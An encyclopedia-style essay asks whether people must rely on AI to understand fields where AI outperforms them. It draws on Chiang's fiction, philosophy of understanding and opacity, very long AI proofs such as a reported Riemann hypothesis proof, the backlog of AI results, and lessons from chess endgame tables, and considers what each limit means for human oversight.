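# Whether people must depend on AI to understand fields in which it surpasses them

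## The question and the argument for answering yes

Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces results in some fields that no human expert could have reached alone. Philosophers of science and AI safety researchers ask whether people can still understand such fields for themselves, or will have to rely on AI for everything they understand about them. The answer matters for oversight, because a person who learns everything about a subject from an AI seems badly placed to judge whether the AI is right about it.

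Ted Chiang's science fiction story *Catching crumbs from the table* (*Nature*, 2000) describes an extreme case. The narrator edits a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. People who received a gene therapy as embryos became far more intelligent than everyone else, and these "metahumans" now do the science. They share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. Journals for everyone else carry translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

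The human scientists who have stayed in the field try to interpret metahuman work. Some decipher translated papers, and experiments recently confirmed one interpretation of ten-year-old genetics papers. Others take metahuman appliances apart to learn the physical principles behind them. A few observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a collider under the Gobi Desert that emits a puzzling stream of neutrinos. The portable detector they use is itself a metahuman device, and no human knows how it works.

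Several features of the story carry over to the real question. People receive a second-hand account and cannot check it against the original. They can sometimes confirm their interpretation by experiment, without help from the minds that produced the account, but the instrument may come from the same source as the claim. The metahumans also do not share human concerns. The editor suspects, for example, that they might never think of a therapy to raise adult intelligence step by step, which ordinary people would badly want.

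Other features of the story do not carry over to AI. Nobody in the story has the job of supervising metahumans, and metahumans owe nobody an explanation. But developers build AI systems, train them to answer in ordinary language, can ask them the same question a hundred times, and can decline to release them. Chiang's humans also live in abundance and lose little if they misread a paper, whereas people who act on an AI's mistaken claim about a drug may be seriously harmed.

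This kind of interpretation can also begin without superior minds. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, a theoretical physicist compares Chiang's scientists with people who calculate how subatomic particles scatter off one another. These researchers work out long formulas by an old, inefficient method, then search the formulas for patterns that would allow a shortcut. The patterns are already in the formulas, but nobody can use them until someone has found them and, with luck, proved that they must hold.

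In 2006, the mathematician Steven Strogatz called this worry "the end of insight". According to John Horgan's *The End of Insight*, Strogatz had noticed that proofs increasingly relied on enormous computer calculations, which could establish whether a statement was true without explaining why. He thought the same would probably happen in science, first in physics and later in biology and the social sciences. In *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (2018), Strogatz imagined a program that would at first produce beautiful, illuminating proofs, but would later go beyond what its readers could understand and become an oracle. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a similar prospect, in which theories predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but no human can understand them.

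### Superhuman fields, oversight and understanding

A superhuman field is a field in which AI reaches correct results that unaided human experts could not reach in any practical time. Parts of mathematics already qualify. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that fills roughly 17 million lines of code, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Most of the disagreement is about whether people can follow such a result once they have it, which the definition leaves open.

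Oversight is the work of people who judge what an AI system produces and have the power to accept it, reject it, correct it or stop the system. Governance frameworks require the humans who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and to make the final decisions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on human oversight. To decide in more than name, a person needs grounds. Content-based oversight looks for them in the answer and in the reasons that come with it. Process-based oversight looks for them in how developers built, trained and tested the system and in how it has performed. (Machine learning researchers also speak of "process supervision", a training method that rewards single steps of reasoning, which is a different thing.)

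Much of the argument depends on the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why it is. Knowledge is easy to pass on. A passenger who hears from a clerk that the next train arrives at 4:15 now knows it as well as the clerk does. Understanding seems to require more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes what that might be. One of its examples is a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. An owner who reads this in the fire officer's report knows the cause, but one who also grasps how faulty wiring starts a fire can see that a lightning rod would have made no difference and that the house next door, wired by the same electrician, is in danger.

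The philosopher Alison Hills calls this further ability "cognitive control". A person who understands can work with the relation between a claim and its reason, for example by drawing new inferences from it. Someone might accept on another's word that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the very needy, but only vaguely grasp how the reason supports the conclusion. A mechanic who understands engines, by contrast, can make sense of one she has never seen before. Not every philosopher thinks such abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge, since knowledge takes ability too, but the examples illustrate what an overseer would want to be able to do.

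Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does, and Linda Zagzebski held that each person has to grasp things first-hand. Their opponents point to easy cases. If someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener at once understands why. On this view, the explanation works because the listener already has the necessary background. If Burnyeat is right, an explanation from an AI system can at most prompt people to do the work of understanding themselves. If his opponents are right, the explanation can itself give people understanding, provided they have the background to receive it, and in a superhuman field they may not.

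Feeling that one understands something does not show that one does. The philosopher Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, and the psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. A fluent explanation from an AI system could presumably produce the feeling without the understanding, so any test of understanding has to measure what the person can do.

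Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, apply the distinction to whole communities. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People could use a vaccine it gave them, but nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding "verified" when researchers have checked it by methods their field accepts, and "understood" when members of the field can also explain, defend and contest it. A field could therefore accumulate verified findings quickly while understanding a shrinking share of them.

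### Four points at which AI can stand in between

A person trying to understand a subject can depend on AI to find a result, explain it, check it, or choose what they see. They can depend on AI for one of these tasks and do the others themselves.

The mildest form of dependence is needing AI to find a result. Suppose an AI system finds a two-page proof that no one had found before. A mathematician can read it in an afternoon, check that each line follows, and teach it the next day without any more help from the system.

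Explanation raises more concerns, as Chiang's translated journals illustrate. An explanation for people has to leave things out, and a reader who cannot follow the full account cannot tell whether the omissions were harmless. The stated reasons may also differ from what led the system to its answer. A reader might accept a simple explanation that fits the cases she has seen but fails on the next one.

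Heidari and Mohseni think AI differs from earlier technology in how its results can be checked. Statistical software automated particular steps and left researchers to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole cycle of research, including the criticism through which people would otherwise catch its errors. Using one AI system to check another helps only to the extent that the two don't make correlated errors, which are mistakes that systems have in common because they share data, methods or origins. An overseer wants independent grounding, meaning reasons to accept or reject a claim that do not rest on the AI being overseen or on systems likely to share its errors. Chiang's neutrino detector does not provide independent grounding, because it comes from the people whose collider it measures.

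Selection is the easiest of these influences to overlook. An AI system that searches the literature, ranks hypotheses or picks twenty results out of ten thousand shapes what its user believes even if every item it shows is true and easy to check, because the user cannot check items they never saw. Heidari and Mohseni point out that outsiders cannot observe whether a researcher really chose a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They also warn that the range of questions will narrow if all researchers ask the same system what to work on, but add that more capable systems might correct for this by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

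### The switched-off test

Dependence on AI is temporary if a person needs AI to understand a claim but can afterwards defend and use the claim without it. Dependence is lasting if she needs further AI outputs each time someone has to explain, check or apply the claim. We can tell the two apart by imagining that the AI is switched off. She keeps the outputs she already has, as a student keeps lecture notes, but cannot ask for more. Her dependence was temporary if she can still defend the claim to a doubter, apply it to the case at hand, extend it to a new case, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

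Heidari and Mohseni recommend something close to this for working scientists. Since nobody can see how a researcher used AI in private, they want examiners, hiring panels and journal reviewers to ask whether the researcher can answer for the work without AI. Their standard applies to the scientific community as a whole, which should keep the ability to explain, challenge and reject claims, and the skills to continue working without relying entirely on one AI system.

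A pocket calculator passes the test for most of its users. After it shows that 37 times 48 is 1,776, someone who learned arithmetic at school can turn it off and still defend the answer (fifty 37s make 1,850, and subtracting two 37s leaves 1,776), use it in a bill, and do the same for 37 times 49. She would also notice if a typing mistake had produced 17,760, since 40 times 50 is only 2,000. Someone who never learned to multiply can copy the answer into the bill but can do none of the rest. Whether a user's dependence on the calculator is temporary or lasting therefore depends on both the person and the claim.

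Closing a textbook tests a student's understanding in the same way as taking away an AI. One student has learned from the book that the moon's gravity causes the tides, and stopped there. Asked why most coasts have two high tides a day when the moon passes overhead only once, he has to open the book again. Another has worked through how the moon's pull varies across the Earth, and can answer without the book. But even if the whole class failed, the book's author would pass, and the class could put its questions to her or to another physicist. Heidari and Mohseni rest much of their case on this point. They accept dependence on human experts because someone still understands the subject and can be questioned and held to account. They think there is no such person when no human understands an AI's output.

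Predicted protein structures give a more mixed result. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists know of no general principle that explains how a given chain will fold. By 2020 they had determined about 170,000 shapes through slow, expensive experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, learned from such data and by 2024 had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a philosophical study of the case, most scientists take a predicted shape at face value and build on it. In drug discovery, they test the molecules they eventually select, but not to confirm the protein's shape.

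Suppose a biologist has downloaded one of these structures and AlphaFold then becomes unavailable. She can still use the prediction to look for molecules that would fit the shape. To defend it, she can cite how often AlphaFold has been right, but she can say little about why this chain should fold this way. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* likens someone in her position to the holder of a lottery ticket, who knows that the odds of winning are tiny but still does not know that this ticket will lose. To get the structure of a protein that is in no database, she would need another AlphaFold run or a new experiment. She could correct a prediction without AlphaFold by using X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy, but only for a few proteins at a time and at considerable expense. Losing AlphaFold does not deprive her of an explanation, because she never had one. She continues to depend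 on AI for new predictions, but can independently check any single structure that is worth the expense.

### The argument in steps

The unavoidability claim is that, above some level of AI capability, people can understand a field only through AI outputs. The argument from this claim to a conclusion about oversight is as follows.

1. Above some level of capability, AI reaches results in a field that no unaided person could reach.
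2. People learn those results, and the reasons for them, only from AI outputs.
3. People have no other adequate way to test the results or the reasons.
4. Someone who cannot test a claim has no better reason to accept it than the reasons to trust its source.
5. So oversight of AI in that field must rest on trust in the process that produces the outputs.

The premise about reach gives little support by itself to the claim that people must depend on AI. Many tools let people do what they could not do unaided, and the existence of telescopes does not mean astronomers must accept claims about the sky on trust. The premise also applies only to AI "above some level", so people could keep AI below that level or forgo such systems in a given field.

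The word "only" makes the premise about learning stronger than it looks, because it rules out people rediscovering a result on their own or working out the reasons from their own experiments. Even so, the premise establishes no more than temporary dependence. A student learns most of what she knows from teachers but can eventually correct them. For the dependence to last, people must also lack the means to judge what they have learned, which is the condition the premise about testing adds.

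That third premise can be false even if human understanding fails completely. Strogatz accepts that insight may end, but he describes an oracle whose calculations and predictions people could still check against experiments and observations, even with no idea why it was always right. Defenders of the premise can reply that a check needs a competent checker. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a dilemma in which using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it, since they get fewer chances and have less incentive to keep their skills. Defenders can add that the instruments, the experimental designs and the criticism may also come to depend on AI. The word "adequate" also needs defining, because a test good enough for a chess move would not be good enough for a vaccine.

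The fourth premise is a general principle about testimony and does not mention AI. A patient who cannot assess a diagnosis relies on the doctor's training, record and accountability. According to the principle, these can be excellent reasons to accept the diagnosis, but the patient has no further reasons drawn from the diagnosis itself.

If all four premises hold, content-based oversight is impossible in that field and only process-based oversight remains. A similar argument is familiar in AI safety. Developers commonly steer models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers they would rate highly. *IIIc. Superalignment*, in the series Situational Awareness, argues that this method will not scale to superhuman systems because it needs people who can understand and supervise the model's behaviour. That argument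 is about controlling what a system does, while the argument about fields is about what people can know, but in both, people can no longer judge the content.

### Versions of the claim

People who assert or deny that dependence on AI is unavoidable often have different claims in mind, and these have different consequences for oversight.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard vocabulary for distinguishing what people cannot do in principle from what they cannot do in practice. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Study can therefore remove opacity only when it is not essential.

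Humphreys also insists that science must consider what is possible in practice, not just in principle. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting. Most of his examples of opacity are practical in this sense, with computations in a simulation that are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

If people cannot understand some results in principle, then no amount of training, time or money will restore content-based oversight of the reasons behind them. Overseers could test the results from outside, trust the process that produced them, or decline to use them. If the obstacle is practical, oversight depends partly on budget. A society could slow the flow of results, pay people to work through them, and accept that most results will have to wait. For that case, Heidari and Mohseni propose starting with findings whose failure would be damaging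 or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people want from science.

The claim can also be about each person or about humanity as a whole. For individuals, such dependence is ordinary, since nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe, and overseers cope by relying on specialists. They then need access to experts who do not depend on the AI in question, and some way to recognise them. If the claim is about humanity as a whole, it means that no such experts exist. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* distinguishes "weak opacity", where few people have the knowledge or it is hard to get, from "strong opacity", where nobody has it or can get it.

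In discussing strong opacity, the same study draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and need not be in any scientist's head. It argues that AlphaFold may therefore embody a principle of protein folding that science knows but no human does. Heidari and Mohseni would not count this as understanding, because they require human members of the community to grasp the principle collectively. On either view, an overseer cannot consult the principle when a particular prediction looks doubtful.

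Finally, the claim can cover some fields or all of them. Fields differ in how easily people can test a result and in which part of the work produces understanding. Heidari and Mohseni say that in a systematic review of published studies, a machine can do the searching and the understanding comes with the synthesis, whereas in ethnography the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method. If the claim holds for only some fields, overseers can treat them one at a time, keeping content-based oversight where checks are good and moving to process-based oversight elsewhere.

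If the claim covers every field, it also covers the study of AI systems. People would then rely on AI outputs for evidence about how developers trained a system, whether the tests were sound and what the record of errors shows, and they would have no independent way to assess that evidence. To trust the process, they would need a further process to support it, and the same question would arise about that one. So anyone who wants process-based oversight to take over where content-based oversight fails must believe that people can still judge evidence about AI systems for themselves.

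## Whether anything lies beyond human understanding

Some results may be impossible for people to understand, however much time and help they have. Dependence on AI would then be unavoidable in principle for those results. But "beyond human understanding" can refer to different obstacles. A result may use concepts that no human mind can form, or its argument may be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Results may also arrive faster than people can absorb them, even if any one of them would be manageable.

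### Concepts no human mind can form

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the first idea its standard form in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that are closed to rats, and people can grasp things that are closed to monkeys, so McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. A property that is closed to us is no less real, and a different sort of mind might grasp it easily.

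McGinn's own example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, and asks how people could discover that property. Introspection acquaints us with experience but not with how it depends on the brain, and observing the brain reveals only cells and chemistry. He argues that theorising doesn't help either, because the concepts people introduce to explain physical observations are also physical and so leave out experience. If there is no other method, people cannot discover the property. The step about theorising is the weakest, since physicists have often introduced concepts very remote from anything they observed. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns one problem and doesn't show how many others are like it.

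The physicist David Deutsch denies that anything lies beyond human understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. He compares them to computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few tasks, but a machine with a certain small set of operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run, so better computers are only faster or larger. Deutsch thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold. An alien or an AI might then outdo us in speed and memory, which people can make up for with tools, but it could not have a kind of explanation that we can't. In his view, anyone who disagrees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation.

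The comparison with computers is not enough to support Deutsch's conclusion. A clerk with enough time and paper could carry out any program by hand, including one that translates Chinese, without understanding Chinese. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Similarly, people may be able to carry out every step of an alien line of thought without understanding why it works.

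Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis (2020), in *The End of Science?*, also criticise McGinn but do not go as far as Deutsch. They think pessimists confuse representing part of the world accurately with grasping that representation intuitively. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict some measurements to many decimal places, for example, though nobody can comfortably picture the theory. They also distinguish what an unaided brain can do from what it can do with "scaffolding", which includes writing, mathematical notation, instruments, computers and the institutions through which people divide up work and correct one another. Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, but a schoolchild can do it with a pencil. Because people can keep combining such aids and inventing new ones, a pessimist would have to show that no possible combination would bring anyone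 closer to an answer, and Boudry, Vlerick and Edis think nobody has shown this.

This seems the most defensible of the three positions, although it shifts the burden of proof without settling the question. A problem beyond human understanding would look much the same to us as one that is merely very hard, because people try for centuries and fail to solve either.

AI is now one of the tools people use to extend their understanding, which raises a difficulty that matters more for oversight. Someone who has learned a notation can use it alone and check how others use it, but someone who can follow a theory only while an AI system keeps translating it is in the position of the human scientists in Chiang's story. Even if Deutsch, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis are correct that nothing is beyond the understanding of people with tools, people could still have a lasting dependence on AI, because the tools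 they need are AI systems.

Mathematics has so far supplied little evidence of closure. AI systems often write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets conventional software check every step. In Lean, they must define each new notion in terms of existing ones, and people devised the most basic ones. A reader can therefore unpack any definition, but she may not see why anyone would want it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has imagined pressing a button and receiving a billion lines that define one function or number after another without giving a reason, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese summary of interviews with mathematicians. Such a proof would give readers an accurate representation without an intuitive grasp of it.

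Other fields have no equivalent of Lean's definitions. A network that predicts protein shapes may rely on internal features that nobody has defined. If an AI system kept using some notion successfully, and years of serious effort failed to teach it to anyone, closure would begin to look plausible, though the failure might still be due to poor teaching by the system.

### Processes that nobody can follow

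Epistemic opacity, as Humphreys defines it, is an obstacle to understanding a process even when people can grasp every concept involved. Each step of a weather simulation is simple arithmetic, but there are far too many steps for anyone to go through.

Philosophers have traditionally built their theories of knowledge around what people can perceive, remember and reason through. Once computers do parts of science that no person could do, people need a way to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. Humphreys calls this difficulty the "anthropocentric predicament". It arises because people still take part in the science. If machines did all of it, for themselves, no human would need to follow the methods.

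Humphreys counts a process as opaque to anyone who does not know *all* the elements that matter for justifying its result, which makes opacity very common. A chemist who reads a thermometer does not know everything relevant to whether her eyes and memory are working properly, so her own observation is opaque to her. People may therefore still be able to understand what an AI system produces even if the system is opaque in this sense.

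A result can be clear even when the process that produced it is opaque. An AI system may find a short proof through billions of internal operations that nobody could trace, but a mathematician can understand the proof without knowing them, just as she can understand a colleague's proof without knowing what happened in his neurons.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main limit on how much people can understand from a model is a lack of evidence connecting it to the thing it is about. For example, doctors cannot follow the calculations of a network that sorts photographs of moles into dangerous and harmless ones. But they already know a good deal about how skin cancer changes the look of a mole, so they can fit the network's successes into an existing explanation. There is no such background knowledge for a network that guesses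 people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, so it would explain very little even if it guessed well.

This reply works best for proofs, because the justification is in the text. It works less well for a bare prediction, which is justified mostly by the process that produced it. For such cases, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can rely on an opaque process if they have good evidence that it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism.

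Ramón Alvarado objects to a different part of Humphreys's account, the claim that essential opacity is due to the nature of the person. His *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) argues that some computational processes are opaque for reasons unrelated to anyone's limitations, so a more capable person would be no better off. For example, software with 100 points at which it takes one of two branches has 2<sup>100</sup> possible paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Greater intelligence would not help with that method, though it might help in finding a shortcut if the program's structure allows one.

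Alvarado's distinction affects how much AI can help people understand a process. If human limits make the process opaque, a more capable AI may be able to follow it and report back, and people will then depend on the report. If the opacity comes from the process itself, the AI cannot follow it any better than people can, and its explanation deserves no special authority. Developers would then do better to build a simpler system or test how the existing one behaves.

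### Arguments too long for a lifetime

Head Topics summarises interviews that took place before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. The interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel about an AI proof of it that Lean had verified but no human could understand. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said people might fail to understand such a proof because it was badly explained, or because it was so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. If it were too complex, mathematicians would become more confident of something they already strongly believed, and their working lives would hardly change. If there were some prospect of understanding it, many would try to decipher it, and AI could help them.

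A badly explained proof can look hopelessly complex at first, so the length of an AI system's first version is poor evidence of how long the argument has to be. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. His version presumably relies heavily on a specialist's background knowledge, but it is still far shorter. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have also shortened the code of the Riemann proof itself, from 17 million lines to 300,000 and then 76,000.

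An argument could be too long for one person to study in a lifetime. As a rough estimate, someone who studied ten pages of difficult mathematics a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would get through 100,000 pages, so a million-page argument would take ten such careers.

Mathematicians already share arguments that none of them has read in full. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Buzzard describes papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole. He thinks this is fine. The largest example is probably the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. About a hundred mathematicians proved it, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. In the early 1980s, experts announced that the proof was complete, but it had a serious gap, which Michael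 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. Since 1994, a group of specialists has been publishing a shorter version, partly because they worry that the people who know the original will die before anyone replaces them.

A group can understand what none of its members could alone, provided that the members know how their parts fit together and keep training successors. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in an interview that researchers could treat an AI proof the same way, dividing it up and studying one part at a time. This would be harder with an AI proof, because the people who classified the simple groups planned the division of labour and could ask one another what a lemma was for. Readers of an AI proof written as uncommented code would have to work out for themselves where its natural parts begin and end.

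Some proofs may be long because no short one exists. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a conventional computer search to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The question was whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This can be done for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. The original proof took up about 200 terabytes. Anyone can understand the question and the strategy of the search, but nobody knows why the colouring fails at 7,825, and there may be no explanation shorter than a vast list of cases.

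In any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. If a computable formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could determine whether a statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every statement, so no such formula exists.

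This doesn't establish that people will often meet such theorems. An AI system must also be able to write down any proof it finds, so the cases that matter for dependence are theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for people but not for the AI. Nobody knows how many interesting theorems are in that range. Showing that a particular theorem is one of them is also very hard, because it requires ruling out every shorter proof, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. People can discover that a proof was only badly explained by explaining it better, but they can rarely rule out that a better explanation exists.

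The interviewees disagreed about how much an unreadable proof would be worth. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin-Madison said he would not consider 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura said such a proof would be a great achievement even if no one understood it at first, as long as people checked the statement being proved and several checking programs agreed. Both could be right, since de Moura was talking about knowing that the hypothesis is true and Ellenberg seems to have wanted something more.

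### Results that arrive faster than people can absorb them

In 2026 the pace of results became a practical problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that on 20 November researchers working with AI announced proofs for two more: the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had released a weaker solution to the Navier–Stokes problem only about two months earlier, in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

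AI solved less famous problems in much greater numbers. On one night in October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers containing at least 372 proofs or partial proofs, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Formal checks had confirmed about 300 of the proofs, and each had taken about three hours of computing time. A specialist could easily need longer than that to read one.

Few people are available to read any given piece of advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's January 2026 interview, *Daniel Litt*, Litt estimated that for some problems, only about ten people in the world understand every word of the statement. He also said that mathematicians were already writing far more papers than referees could check carefully.

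Suppose 100 results arrive every month and people absorb 20 of them, meaning that someone can explain and defend those 20 without AI. The backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 960 after a year. If people take the results in order, one that arrives at the end of the year waits 48 months, and one that arrives a year later waits 96. At the same rate, the proofs and partial proofs from that one night in October would take about a year and a half to absorb, if nothing else arrived.

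In the model, results are separate and equally difficult, but real results aren't. A good general theory can make hundreds of results easy at once, much as a textbook chapter can replace a shelf of old papers. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI tools would let mathematicians solve thousands of problems at once and study the outcomes statistically. People could then understand how a whole class of problems behaves without understanding each proof. But if new results build on unread ones, a reader may have to work through a long chain of short proofs, in effect one very long proof, before she can start on the latest.

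Results also have to attract readers. William Thurston described a human precedent in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). In the 1970s, he proved major theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers). Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was "cleaning it out". Thurston did not think he had exhausted the subject, but he thought he had published his theorems in a form that gave others too little help in learning to think as he did. In his later work, he put much more effort into building a community that shared the background.

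Tao made a similar complaint about the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared the proof to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves barren land behind. He said this soon after the announcement, when hardly anyone had had time to study the proof, so his remark is better evidence about how the result arrived than about what people will eventually learn from it.

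### Whether AI help removes the dependence

AI could also help people absorb new results faster. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind told the interviewer that he expects AI to become better than people at interpreting and explaining proofs, as well as finding them. He said language models already patiently explain things he does not know in his own area of expertise, and thought they might break down complicated new proofs in the same way.

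Such explanations might raise the number of results people seem to absorb from 20 a month to 100. The backlog would stop growing, though the 960 results already in it would remain. Readers could then be tested without the AI. If they could defend all 100 results and apply them to new cases, their dependence was temporary, and AI help has solved the problem. If they passed the test on only 60, then 40 results a month would be leaving the backlog without anyone understanding them independently. After a year, there would be 480 results that people could discuss only with an AI's help. The dependence would have moved from finding results to explaining them, and it would be harder to notice because people would wrongly believe they understood those results.

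Litt gives a reason to expect human understanding to fall somewhat short. He told Epoch AI that an AI "can't understand something for me", even if it surpassed him in every respect. When he tells his students how to think about a mathematical object, he gives them only a hint, which they have to unpack by working with the object themselves. Better explanations would presumably shorten that work, but each person would still have to do it. If he is right, people can absorb only as much as they have time to study, while AI systems can produce results as fast as computing power allows.

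People don't need to absorb everything, however. An overseer mainly needs to understand the results that someone is about to act on, and a field can set the kind of priorities that Heidari and Mohseni propose. Somebody then has to choose which 20 of every 100 results get attention, and if an AI system chooses, people depend on it to select what they study.

Faster solutions may also leave people with fewer questions of their own. Defector describes good conjectures as a limited resource that mathematicians used to renew by finding new ones while they struggled with the old. If AI systems then choose the questions too, the backlog could keep growing, with results that fewer people already had a reason to care about.

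### What each limit would support

Cognitive closure would support the strongest version of the claim about human limits, since it would be a limit in principle and would apply to all of humanity. But it fits poorly with the claim that people must depend on AI for understanding, because people who were closed to a theory could not come to understand it through AI outputs either. They could only use the theory and perhaps test its predictions. Nobody has yet identified an AI result that is clearly beyond human understanding in this way.

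Some particular results may be beyond human understanding in practice because the arguments for them are too long. An individual may never be able to work through a very long proof, but a well-organised group can. A result is beyond humanity as a whole only if even a group could not work through the shortest available argument for it, and people will seldom know for certain that this is the case.

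The pace at which AI produces results supports the claim that people must depend on it to understand most of a field at a given time, but not any particular result, because people can always choose to study that result first. Of the limits on human understanding, pace has the most evidence from 2026. It is also the one people can do most about, by paying more readers, asking for better explanations before publication, or slowing the release of results.

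## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go players have had superhuman programs for longer than almost anyone else. A computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a 1997 match. In 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, a game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. Players have had years to learn from what the programs found, so their experience is some of the best evidence on whether dependence on AI is temporary.

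### The human window

Long before chess and Go programs became superhuman, the computer scientist Donald Michie argued that machine learning should make programs more accurate and also produce knowledge that their users can understand (*Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, 1982). He used the term "human window" for the range of machine knowledge that people can also use. People have limited memories and calculate slowly, so a method is outside the window if it requires storing millions of separate facts or examining millions of positions a second. Rules and concepts can be inside it, because they let someone play well with a modest amount of memory and calculation.

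Chess endgame tables are far outside the window. To build one, a programmer lists every possible arrangement of a few pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards. Positions where some move gives checkmate are marked as wins in one move, and the process continues until every position has a value. A program that looks up its moves in the finished table plays perfectly. Tables now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including some wins that take more than 500 moves.

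In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Chess books treated this as a routine win for the queen, but the masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day could not beat the table's defence. Michie (1985) wrote that they wanted to know its strategy, but the answer in every case was "It's in the table." Masters discuss a position in terms of goals, risks and tactical ideas, but the table contained none of these. Michie wanted engineers to build a "conceptual interface" that would let people and machines share knowledge in those terms.

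People could still learn something from playing against the table. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against the table's rook within the 50 moves the rules allow. He failed, studied the ending, and tried again. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move, though perfect play would have taken about 30. He no longer needed the table to win, but he had to find usable ideas for himself.

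Programs that learn rules from examples do not automatically produce rules that people can understand. Alen Shapiro observed in his doctoral thesis that computer-generated rules had tended to be hard for their users to understand. He had a chess expert divide each problem into smaller ones, so that the program could learn a short rule for each. People could understand these rules, and the rules classified the endgames correctly. Because the method relies on an expert to divide the problems, it probably works best in fields that people already understand fairly well.

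### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988 Michie distinguished weak, strong and ultra-strong machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues wrote in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) that most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. They also ran what they describe as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

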